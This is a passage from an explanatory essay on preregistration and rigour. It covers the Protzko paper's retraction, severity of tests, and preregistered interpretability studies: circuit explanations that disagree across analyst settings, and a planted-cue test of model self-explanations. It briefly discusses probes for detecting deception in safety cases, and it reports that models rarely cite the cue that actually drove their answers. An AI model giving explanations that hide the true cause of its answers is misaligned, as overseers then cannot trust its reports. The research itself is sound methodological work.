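Bak-Coleman and Devezer also argue that an observational design cannot support the causal claim, in an earlier version of the critique quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). All four laboratories used all of the practices, and no comparison group worked without them. The 86% might be due more to the choice of effects than to the practices, since all 16 effects could be tested with simple online experiments. The comparison with earlier projects is also unreliable if those projects covered very different kinds of studies. Devezer and Erkan Buzbas have since argued that an average replication rate across such a mixture has no stable meaning, as Rubin reports in *Critical Metascience Roundup*.

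UNSW Business School's *Retracted by Nature Human Behavior* (2024) reports that the journal warned readers in December 2023 that it was considering criticisms of the paper. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The notice listed four concerns: misstated hypotheses and a lack of transparency about them, no preregistration for the analyses supporting the claim in the paper's title, outcomes chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting.

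Hullman also found that the paper used "original discovery" inconsistently, sometimes for an effect from a pilot study and sometimes for one from a confirmatory test. If the careful practices were supposed to explain the whole path from discovery to replication, they had to apply to the pilots too. According to the paper, the laboratories had preregistered every pilot, but Hullman found only a handful of these preregistrations. Two peer reviewers, Tal Yarkoni and Malte Elson, had complained to the journal about missing information on the pilots before the paper came out.

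The authors agreed to the retraction because the paper had wrongly described the analysis of the overall project as preregistered, which they called an embarrassing mistake. They disputed the journal's other concerns, said they too wanted to learn more about the pilot phase, and said they planned to submit a new version. In the comments below Hullman's post, one of the critique's two authors rejected this account. The critic wrote that a mistake about preregistration did not explain why the paper had obscured the project's original purpose, and that the journal had only left open the possibility of a new paper.

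The laboratories got significant results in 55 of 64 replication attempts, and the retraction does not change that. Large, preregistered replications remain good evidence that those particular effects are real. The paper's error was in combining the studies through an unregistered analysis and drawing a causal conclusion that seemed more credible because the individual studies were registered. A safety case could have much the same problem if a developer preregistered ten tests of individual probes, but chose how to combine them into an overall claim about the model only after running them.

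### Does preregistration make a test more severe?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends preregistration without relying on replication rates. On her account, a hypothesis has passed a *severe test* if it would probably have failed that test had it been false. Severity depends on everything the researcher did, including analyses left out of the article. If a researcher plans several tests but reports only the significant one, the hypothesis has passed a less severe test than readers assume. Readers can see from a preregistered plan which tests are missing. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who co-wrote the 96% study, therefore argues that preregistration lets others judge how capable a test was of proving a prediction wrong.

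Rubin accepts this argument for Mayo's idea of severity, provided that the researcher treats the plan as fixed. He denies that it works for Karl Popper's, which Lakens has also cited in support. Popper measured severity as

severity = p(e given h and b) / p(e given b)

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. A test is severe if the hypothesis makes the evidence much more likely than it would otherwise be. If the evidence has a 90% probability under the hypothesis and 10% on background knowledge alone, severity is 9. The researcher's intentions and discarded analyses do not appear in the formula. For Popper, other scientists provide the protection against bias, because they will be eager to criticise a claim and to test it again.

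This is a fair reading of Popper, but the severity of a test depends on what counts as the evidence, e. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent analyses and reports the only significant one. If e is "this analysis was significant", its probability without a real effect is 5%, and severity can be as high as 20. If e is "at least one of 20 analyses was significant", its probability without a real effect is about 64%, and severity cannot exceed about 1.6. Rubin would say that the first description matches the researcher's public claim, and that critics can test that claim themselves. Critics often can in psychology, but outsiders usually cannot test claims about an unreleased AI model, so they have more need to know how many analyses the developer ran.

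Rubin's other argument concerns departures from the plan. Advocates of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison", meaning that researchers may change it for good reasons. Suppose a plan specifies Student's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages that assumes the two groups vary equally. The data violate that assumption, so the researcher switches to Welch's t-test, which does not need it. The switch is sensible, but Mayo's severity depends on how the procedure would perform over many repetitions, and other samples would have called for other changes. Nobody can list all of those changes in advance, so Rubin concludes that the false positive rate rises by an unknown amount, which makes severity unknown too. A researcher who sticks to the plan is no better off, because the planned test will be invalid for some samples.

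Lakens thinks that other scientists can judge whether a departure made a test more or less severe, partly from what the alternative analyses would have shown. This view seems better for most practical cases. If a researcher could choose between two t-tests, each with a false positive rate of 5%, the overall rate cannot exceed 10% and will normally be much closer to 5% because the tests nearly always agree, so the increase can be small even when its exact size is unknown. Disclosure also allows a direct check. In one study that Claesen's team examined, the researchers excluded four people under an unplanned rule, said so, and reported that including them changed none of the results. Rubin's argument is stronger when a plan leaves many choices open or when researchers make changes without reporting them, and the surveys suggest that both are common.

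Rubin accepts that strict preregistration can work in industrial quality control, where people understand the test conditions and know the costs of each kind of error. Some safety tests are becoming more like this. A developer that runs the same detector on every new model, with a fixed false alarm rate, is inspecting a product more than testing a theory. But a new model may represent deception differently from the last one, so the developer cannot assume that the old conditions still hold.

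A more basic objection is that preregistration does not improve a weak theory. A researcher can register a lucky guess, see it confirmed, and still not know why it was right. Rubin worries that preregistration gives such guesses undeserved credit. After the Protzko case, Hullman warned researchers not to expect these practices to turn their results into solid science. Haeffel wants better theories, tested by experiments designed to decide between rival theories. These objections are not a reason to avoid preregistration, which was never a method for inventing theories, but they do limit what a passed test can support. If a probe detects 95% of lies in a preregistered test, the test alone gives no reason to expect 95% on a different kind of lie. Justifying that expectation requires an account of what the probe is detecting.

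### Attempts in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have long had a safeguard that psychologists lacked. They hold out part of their data as a test set, train a model on the rest, and evaluate it on the test set. Using the test set once, with a metric chosen beforehand, is close to a confirmatory test. But researchers often use the same test set many times and keep the version of the model that scores best.

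Information about the test set can also get into the training process by accident, which researchers call *data leakage*. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reanalysed studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Complex models had seemed far better than older statistical methods, but the advantage largely disappeared once they corrected the errors.

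Preregistration would help with only part of this. A plan that fixes the test set, the metric and the number of attempts makes repeated testing visible. But if the plan calls for filling in missing values with averages from the whole dataset before splitting it, the test data will influence the training data even when researchers follow the plan exactly. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a different tool, a "model info sheet" on which researchers explain why each type of leakage is absent. A stage 1 reviewer might also catch the mistake in the plan, which is one advantage of registered reports over unreviewed plans.

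The most direct trial of registered reports in machine learning took place at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Workshops in 2020 and 2021 invited researchers to submit proposals without results. Reviewers assessed the idea and the experimental protocol. Researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments and could publish the outcome. The main conference kept its usual format, in which reviewers see the results before they decide.

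In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Jake Hofman, Hullman and colleagues applied the lighter version to studies that build predictive models. They wrote a short template and tried it out with machine learning researchers. The template is meant to expose unintended reuse of the test set and decisions that depend on the data, though they acknowledge that it cannot address every problem. Vaccaro's 2026 proposal for experiments on AI agents extends the idea to the behaviour of finished models.

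Visualization research, a branch of computer science that studies how to display data, has had a similar debate. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, recommend preregistration for controlled experiments and performance benchmarks, but see less value in it for design work, where researchers revise their aims as they go. They report that preregistration is still far from normal in their field. One of them, Miriah Meyer, thinks it could do harm if reviewers began to judge design research by the standards of hypothesis testing. The group also preregistered a language-model analysis of its own panel discussion, including the exact prompts, and then had to disclose that it had added an instruction to one of them.

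The low uptake in machine learning probably has several causes. Some of the work is exploratory engineering, for which Besançon and colleagues would not expect much benefit. Researchers may also feel that benchmarks already serve the same purpose. Conferences with fixed deadlines leave little time for a second round of review, and the model under study might be out of date by the time it ended. Machine learning also has no equivalent of medical journals' threat to reject unregistered trials, so a researcher who preregisters takes on more work and a greater risk of reporting a null result than competitors who don't.

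It is also harder in machine learning to prove that a plan came before the results. A psychologist who registers a study of 1,500 people before recruiting them cannot easily have seen the results. A machine learning researcher may be able to run an experiment in an afternoon, register the plan that evening with a genuine timestamp, and repeat the experiment the next day. To rule this out, somebody else has to control the data or the model until the plan is registered, for example by keeping a test set secret or choosing a model that the researcher has not yet been able to examine.

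## A preregistered test of whether circuit explanations agree

Some interpretability researchers have begun to preregister their studies. In August 2026 Ajay Pravin Mahale, an independent researcher, published *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preregistered test of whether an explanation of a model depends on who produces it. The idea behind the test comes from auditing. Two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same software, and differ only in settings that both could defend, should reach the same conclusion.

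*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

### One task, 18,480 analyses

Mahale used a standard test case called *indirect object identification*. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which a model should complete with "Mary". Mahale's study used GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads that move information between words and 12 blocks that process the information further. Mahale counted 32,491 connections between these components, and each circuit in the study is a selection of those connections.

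To find a circuit, the software compares each prompt with a corrupted version, for example one with three different names, so that the clue to the right answer is gone. It estimates how much the model's output would change if a given connection carried information from the corrupted prompt instead of the original. It then keeps the connections with the largest effects, and a threshold determines how many. The analyst has to make seven choices along the way:

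- the discovery objective, which is the quantity used to score each connection (7 options)
- the ablation method (7 options)
- the kind of corrupted prompt (4 options, which matter for only five of the ablation methods)
- the metric for judging the finished circuit (4 options)
- the threshold on that metric (3 options)
- the wording of the prompts (2 options)
- the random seed, which selects the sample of prompts (5 options)

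The five ablation methods that use corrupted prompts give 5 × 4 = 20 combinations, and the other two methods bring the total to 22. This makes 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Each search has 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of metric and threshold, for a total of 18,480 analyses. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and planned to run them all. Psychologists call this a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers report the results of every defensible combination of choices instead of picking one.

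Miller and colleagues had already shown that such choices matter. The discoverers of the best-known circuit for this task reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Under another reasonable ablation method, the same circuit's median score was well over 100%. This is partly because different ablation methods remove different information. Setting a component to zero also destroys information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its average value preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

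### What the AI Act asks for

Mahale turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

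None of these provisions mentions circuits. According to *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), the phrase about general logic was already in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, where it explained the term "design specifications". A provider could plausibly meet this requirement by describing how it designed and trained the system. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) note in *From Regulation to Interaction* that the Act gives little technical guidance on explainability, and Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) also think that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to comply. Mahale's test therefore matters mainly for providers who choose to file circuit evidence and for developers who use such evidence in a safety case.

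Mahale used a fixed program to write the statements rather than a language model, because variation in a language model's answers would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits. In the main version, each statement names the part of the model that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible statements. A simpler version names only the layers, and a more detailed one adds which part of the prompt mattered most.

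### The flip rate and the filing criterion

The *flip rate*, F, is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all statements] / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of analyses and n is the number that gave a particular statement. Mahale's filing criterion uses the *modal share*, the share of analyses that gave the most common statement. Evidence is fit to file at tolerance α if

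modal share ≥ 1 − α

Suppose seven of ten analyses attribute a behaviour to the early layers, two to the late layers and one to the middle layers. The sum is 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 44, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 44/90, or about 0.51. The modal share is 0.7. The loosest tolerance in Mahale's plan, α = 0.20, requires a modal share of at least 0.8, so the evidence fails.

If one of the two "late" analyses had come out "early", the modal share would have been 0.8 and the evidence would have passed the filing criterion. The flip rate would still have been 0.38, above the 0.20 limit for stability in Mahale's plan. The filing criterion is therefore more lenient at this tolerance.

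The criterion measures agreement, so ten analyses that share a mistake would pass it. The result also depends on which analyses are included. Under Mahale's proposed protocol, the company lists the settings it considers defensible, with a citation for each. Mahale sees this as an advantage because the regulator does not have to decide which setting is correct. But a company could raise the modal share by listing mostly settings that give similar answers, so it would be safer for a regulator or standards body to set the list before anyone runs the analyses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims, which might be a starting point.

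### How far the explanations disagreed

Of the 18,480 planned analyses, 15,840 ran and 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate among these was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.725 to 0.738), far above the preset threshold of 0.20. The modal share was 41%, about half of what the loosest tolerance required. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common, at 28%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers.

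The headline figure probably overstates the disagreement between competent analysts, because it mixes circuits of very different sizes. The smallest had 10 connections and the largest had 10,000, nearly a third of the model's connections. All 2,067 of the largest circuits led to the most common statement, and they account for two-thirds of the analyses that produced it. Lists of the ten and the ten thousand most important connections could both be accurate but concentrated in different layers.

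| What varies | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Full statement, all circuits | 0.73 |
| Full statement, same metric for every analysis | 0.59 |
| Layers only, all circuits | 0.57 |
| Layers only, comparing circuits of the same size | 0.27 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, and 0.27 is still above 0.20. But 0.27 is an average over circuit sizes with very different flip rates. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always led to the same statement as others of their size. At every size from 10 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate for the full statement was between 0.34 and 0.58. An explanation has to be fairly small to be of much use, so this range may be more relevant than the average.

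The metric had the largest influence on the disagreement, but no single setting accounts for it. Fixing any one of the other six choices would leave the flip rate at 0.70 or higher.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similar instability by randomly resampling the prompts 100 times and searching for a circuit each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either. Changing the method could reduce the overlap further. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 small, two versions of one method gave circuits that overlapped by 9%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap under resampling is at least 80%. Mahale, who varied far more than the prompts, found a median overlap of 4%.

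Méloux and colleagues point out that this instability does not prove that a model has no uniquely correct circuit, because more data or better estimates might reduce the instability. An earlier study from the same group examined whether a uniquely correct circuit exists in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, so better estimates would not have singled one out, at least in those networks.

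### How Mahale kept to the plan

Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026, six days before the date on the paper, and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible result. Mahale also kept a deviation log that allowed additions but no deletions.

For one of the seven discovery objectives, all 220 searches crashed because of an error in the software library. Because the study was also testing the library, Mahale chose not to fix the error and reported the resulting loss of 2,640 analyses.

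Another 8,279 analyses, 52% of those that ran, found no circuit that met the threshold. The success rate was nearly 100% for analyses that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model loses when the circuit is removed, but only 22% for those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the final set instead of the planned 25%. Mahale had noticed the imbalance in a small pilot and disclosed it before locking the plan, but the 0.73 still comes from an arbitrary mix of metrics. Giving each metric equal weight in the plan would have avoided this.

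One of Mahale's preregistered hypotheses was that the discovered circuits would have about the same flip rate as random selections of connections of the same sizes. The discovered circuits had a flip rate of 0.73 and the random ones 0.68, so Mahale rejected the hypothesis, as the plan required. Mahale did not present this as a finding that circuit discovery is less consistent than random selection. A random selection of 1,000 or more connections touches every component, so it always produces the same statement, and this lowers the overall flip rate for random circuits. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more consistent, with a flip rate of 0.27 against 0.42 for the random ones.

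Mahale was just as careful with a result that supported the plan's predictions. The statements differed more often than the circuits' answers to individual prompts, and the gap of 0.33 exceeded the preset threshold of 0.10. *Explanation Multiplicity* also breaks this result down by size, and the gap was below 0.10 at six of the ten sizes. Neither the breakdown nor the 0.27 for circuits of equal size was a preregistered outcome, so it is safer to treat both as exploratory.

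### What a plan in the author's own repository can prove

Mahale kept the plan in a public Git repository, marked with a tag and a timestamp. Git lets an owner set a commit's date and rewrite the history afterwards, so the timestamp alone should not convince a sceptic. An independent registry that locks each plan on arrival would establish when Mahale wrote it.

Even if the date is genuine, Mahale could have run the analysis before then, since GPT-2 small and the software are free to download. Nothing suggests that he or she did, but readers have to trust the stated order of events. They can check whether the published rules match the plan and whether the stored results produce the published numbers. The final analysis needs no specialised hardware.

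The timing also matters less here than it would in most studies, because Mahale reported every combination of settings and so could not pick the most convenient one. Mahale still had some freedom in choosing the options and writing the rule for the statements, such as where to draw the line between a sparse and a moderate circuit. Nine other ways of drawing those lines gave flip rates between 0.70 and 0.77.

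The flip rate of 0.73 also went against the author's earlier commercial interest in circuit analysis. Mahale had built Glassbox, a circuit-analysis tool that generates documentation for the AI Act. Its website claimed that the Act requires circuit-level documentation, which it does not, and called mechanistic interpretability "the only path to verifiable AI compliance".

### Whether different circuits do the same work

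Mahale's circuits might look different and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but the connections that seemed specific to one frequency helped almost as much with the others, and circuits that shared as little as 21% of their connections performed alike. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the search may be finding one of many interchangeable circuits. If so, a flip in Mahale's statements might reflect only which circuit the search happened to find.

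Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so Mahale concluded that they were not interchangeable.

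This is only a partial answer. The smallest circuits got about 51% of prompts right. If a circuit counts as right whenever it prefers the correct name to the other one, that is no better than random guessing, which would also produce a kappa near zero. The low agreement between these circuits therefore doesn't tell us whether accurate circuits are equivalent. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. Their kappa was below 0.05, so they made different mistakes, but few of them. Setting a minimum accuracy in the plan would have limited the test to circuits that a competent analyst might file.

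Simple agreement is not decisive in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study either. In the four larger models they studied, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But those circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so they would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Their better evidence comes from an intervention test, and Mahale ran no comparable one. They replaced the model's internal activity on one prompt with its activity on a prompt from another frequency band, and the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

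Even if Mahale's circuits were equivalent, the filed statements would still not be justified. A reader told that a behaviour depends on the late layers will expect those layers to matter more than the early ones. If an equally good circuit is concentrated in the early layers, the statement mostly reflects the analyst's settings. A company could honestly file the weaker claim that this circuit is one of several that can produce the behaviour.

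That weaker claim would often not be enough for a safety case. Suppose a developer finds a circuit for a harmful behaviour and disables it. This gives little assurance if another circuit can produce the same behaviour, and researchers who disabled important attention heads have seen backup heads compensate. The developer would need to show that no such circuit remains. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes making credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

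### One small model and one task

Mahale tested one task in GPT-2 small, using one software library and only circuits made of attention heads and processing blocks. The flip rate could be quite different for circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, or for a current commercial model. Mahale does not predict whether it would rise or fall with scale. Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in two Llama models with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 small. This gives some reason to doubt that larger models will be easier, though they also used simple language tasks.

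Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, with 924 searches instead of 1,540. The plan states which results would count as a replication and which as a refutation. None of the searches had run when *Explanation Multiplicity* appeared, and Mahale promised to report the outcome either way.

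## Interpretability studies that froze their thresholds and reported the misses

Mahale's thresholds measured agreement between analysts. Other researchers have set thresholds in advance for claims about what a model computes, and some have published results that missed them. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability can help to evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their view, a falsifiable claim about the cause of a fault must identify a stable component, changing that component must have predictable effects, and the criteria for success or failure must be clear. They think many current claims don't meet these standards.

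In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) applied criteria of this kind to the explanations that language models give for their own answers. A model asked why it chose an answer may draw on whatever led it to that answer, or it may construct a plausible reason from the answer alone. Reading the explanation cannot show which occurred, because the model could draw on a cause without mentioning it.

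### A planted cause

Eftekharizadeh asked each model 2,116 multiple-choice questions twice, once with an extra sentence in front: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The expert's answer was always wrong. The three main models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, chose that wrong answer on about 22% of questions without the extra sentence, and adding it raised this rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. Each model then had to continue from the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The models credited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model.

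Eftekharizadeh therefore knew what had caused most of the answers before looking inside the models. To test whether the explanations also depended on the cue, Eftekharizadeh wrote a second version of each prompt in which the expert recommended a different wrong answer. Both versions told the model it had chosen X, so only the explanation could differ. If the explanation draws on the model's internal representation of the cue, changing that representation should shift the explanation towards the one the model would give after the second cue.

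### Three kinds of evidence and their controls

Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a model uses a piece of information. Each can look convincing for reasons unrelated to that information, so each needs its own *specificity control*, a comparison that keeps everything about an intervention except the variable the claim is about. Eftekharizadeh accepts that no match is perfect and asks researchers to measure and report the remaining differences.

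In *attribution*, researchers look for a small set of components that accounts for most of an effect. In an early test, 24 components had 2.42 times as much influence on the explanation as random components of the same type from the same layers. But some components have a large influence because the model needs them to write fluent text. Eftekharizadeh had required the ratio to reach 2 on a separate set of questions, and the average effect to be at least twice its standard deviation. The ratio reached only 1.85, and the average effect was 0.57 times its standard deviation.

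In *transport*, researchers use activation patching. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. On a scale where 1 is the effect of swapping the cue in the prompt, this moved the explanation by 0.194. As a control, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from a run with the other cue, which moved it by 0.189. These two numbers split the effect into two parts:

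generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.19

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Almost the whole effect came from inserting foreign activations, regardless of which cue they carried. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to an alignment error that placed activations from the cue's words onto other words. With the alignment corrected, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

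In *recovery*, researchers fit a direction in the activations that predicts the information, then edit the activations along that direction. The model may contain the information without using it, so Eftekharizadeh made the same edits along two control directions. One was a random direction that matched the typical spread of the model's activations. The other was fit the same way as the real direction, but with scrambled labels for which answer each cue recommended.

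Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for the final test, to avoid trying methods until one seemed to work. A formula used each question's identifier to assign it to a group, so nobody could pick easy questions for the test. Eftekharizadeh could revise a method on the development questions, had to freeze it after the selection questions, and could analyse the test questions only once. Attribution and transport failed in development and never reached the test, but the paper reports both.

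The first version of recovery also failed in development. It used a single direction for all cues, although a cue could recommend any of up to seven options. One question also accounted for 84% of the average. Eftekharizadeh replaced this version with one that estimates a separate pattern for each option. This was a fair use of the development questions because Eftekharizadeh had not yet seen whether editing the activations would affect the explanation.

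### A direction that predicted the cue but failed the test

The final version of recovery works as follows:

1. Run each question with both cues, and record the activations at the point where the model is about to answer. The method treats these as the sum of a part that depends on the question, a part that depends on the recommended option, and noise.
2. Subtract one run from the other. The question's part cancels, which leaves the difference between the two options.
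3. Estimate the options' parts from four-fifths of the questions, and use them to predict the difference for the remaining fifth.
4. Edit the activations along the predicted direction, either by erasing what lies along it or by replacing that with its value under the other cue.
5. Measure how far the probabilities for the explanation's first word move towards their values under the other cue.
6. Repeat the edits with the control directions.

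The plan compared the two effects with a ratio:

ratio = |effect of the control direction| / |effect of the cue direction|

Passing required the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to be below 0.50, so that a control could account for less than half of the effect. The cue direction's effect also had to be distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be less than a tenth of the effect of swapping the cue in the prompt. The table gives the results on the test questions, with effects as percentages of a full swap.

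| Model | Rise in wrong answers due to the cue | R² of the predicted difference | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68 points | 0.94 | none detected | none detected | fail |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 points | 0.97 | none detected | 0.01% | fail |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 points | 0.95 | 0.28% | none detected | fail |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 30 points | 0.94 | none detected | 0.05% | pass on replacing |

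The R² of 0.95 for Llama-3.2-3B means that the fitted patterns accounted for 95% of the difference the cue made to the activations on held-out questions. Erasing the direction also had the largest effect in the study, significantly greater than erasing the random direction in all three runs. A researcher who had used only the random-direction control could have reported a success.

The scrambled-label direction, however, reproduced between 61% and 76% of the effect. Its edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so unusually large edits cannot explain this. Eftekharizadeh had set no rule for combining the three runs, but the real direction failed the scrambled-label comparison in all three, so the verdict did not depend on such a rule.

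Eftekharizadeh describes the scrambled-label comparison as a stress test that does not perfectly isolate the cue. It may also be too strict. The scrambled fit uses the same activation differences as the real fit but with the wrong labels, so its directions are mixtures of real differences between cues. Erasing one of these directions could remove some information about the cue, so even a genuine effect might fail the test.

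### Why a miss means only "not established"

Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, if a direction fails its control, the experiment has not established a link between the cue and the explanation, though one may still exist. The experiment edited one direction at one position, and the model might use the cue elsewhere or encode it in a form the edit doesn't affect. The sentence about the expert also remained in the prompt while the model generated its explanation, so the cue could have affected the explanation despite the edit.

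The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. Eftekharizadeh used the layer where the cue was easiest to predict, which was the second or third in every model. Early layers stay close to the words of the prompt, and the model may use the cue in a much later layer. Choosing the layer where an edit had the largest effect would have been worse, because that search would have favoured a positive result. The same uncertainty applies when a developer uses these methods to look for a deceptive mechanism and finds none.

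The primary outcome, the wording of the explanation, was also a problem because the edits were so small that they almost never changed a word. In one run on Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements were exactly zero. Eftekharizadeh discovered this after registering the plan but before analysing the test questions, and based every conclusion on the word probabilities instead. Researchers in the clinical trials that COMPare examined often made such changes without reporting them, but Eftekharizadeh left the wording labelled as the primary outcome and stated that it could not support any conclusion.

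Readers still have to trust this order of events, because Eftekharizadeh names no outside registry that held the plan.

### One pass, with two other explanations

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added after the other three models, met the criterion when the edit replaced the cue's value. The effect was about 0.05% of a full swap, and the scrambled-label direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of it. Eftekharizadeh recorded a pass but gave two reasons not to conclude that the explanation uses the cue.

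One reason is that the edits differed in size. Those along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled-label direction, and twelve times as large as those along the random one. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, an edit as large as the cue direction's would raise the scrambled-label direction's share of the effect to between 42% and 65%. This is a rough calculation, but the range includes the 50% limit.

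The other reason is that swapping the cue changes more than the option the expert recommends. The first cue agrees with the answer the model is explaining and the second contradicts it, so the model might be responding to the disagreement rather than to the particular option.

Eftekharizadeh left the pass in place and reported both problems beside it, rather than rescaling the edits or tightening the criterion afterwards. Results from the same model show why the test questions had to be separate from the selection questions. Erasing the direction had a statistically clear effect of 0.18% on the selection questions, but the estimate on the test questions was −0.06%, with a confidence interval that included zero.

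### Failure branches written in advance

*Located but Not Releasable*, by Xining Xun, is about a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect. In some of these questions, two quantities rise together even though raising one would lower the other. The model tended to answer according to the correlation, although earlier work had found the correct causal structure in its activations. Xun wanted to make the model use that structure.

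Before each experiment, Xun archived the thresholds and the prewritten conclusions with a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash doesn't prove when the file was written, and Xun kept the hashes in a private log before releasing them, so they have much the same weakness as the timestamps in Mahale's repository.

The first three tests, which Xun calls gates, all failed:

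- Xun required a measurable link between the internal signal and the model's behaviour in at least 25 of 50 problems, and found one in 11.
- The model's internal representations had to be similar for two types of evidence, with a score of at least 0.7. The scores were below 0.07.
- A probe had to keep working on unfamiliar kinds of problem. On the hardest kind it scored 0.366, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

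These failures ruled out simply reading the right answer from the activations, so Xun tried changing the activations instead. Xun copied in activations from a second run, in which the misleading evidence had no influence. This method passed its thresholds, restoring 89% of the desired change in behaviour on average. But only 48 of the 608 problems Xun screened were suitable, and the method requires already having the second run.

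Xun then built a system that would work without the second run. When a detector flagged that the model needed help, the system added a fixed direction to the activations. The model's pull towards the misleading correlation had to fall to 0.08 or less, but it stayed at 0.38. Xun first recorded that the added direction had disturbed the model without helping it. The individual records showed that the detector had not fired on any of the 2,400 outputs that needed help, although it had fired on about 7% of those that did not. Xun corrected the log and published the mistake.

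This miss did not show whether the added direction would have worked if the detector had fired. Xun archived an amendment to the plan and repeated the experiment without a detector. The pull fell to 0.31 at half strength and 0.26 at full strength, both still more than three times the limit. Xun did not run a planned follow-up experiment, because the plan ruled it out if this test failed.

Xun had written in advance that this outcome would mean the whole family of linear interventions at this site falls short. That conclusion is too strong, because Xun had tested only two strengths and a few closely related directions, and the pull was still falling at the higher strength. Eftekharizadeh's "not established" would have been a better conclusion to specify for a failure.

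### Rejected hypotheses and missed bars

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper for ICML 2026, proposes a three-stage test called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on models they have not yet examined. They then intervene on the proposed mechanism, with controls. Finally, they check whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

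Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple, older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The proposed mechanism involved internal dimensions that stay constant whatever the input. Bugaud rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses because they missed their preregistered thresholds. The main prediction scored 0.97 on 300 new models, measured on the same scale as Xun's probe. Interventions on the mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 cases, and the claim also held in all 160 tests on a problem scaled up 12.5 times.

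Knowing how many hypotheses were rejected helps readers judge the two that passed. If all 15 hypotheses were false and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, two or more would still pass about 17% of the time. The result on 300 new models is much better evidence than the two passes alone.

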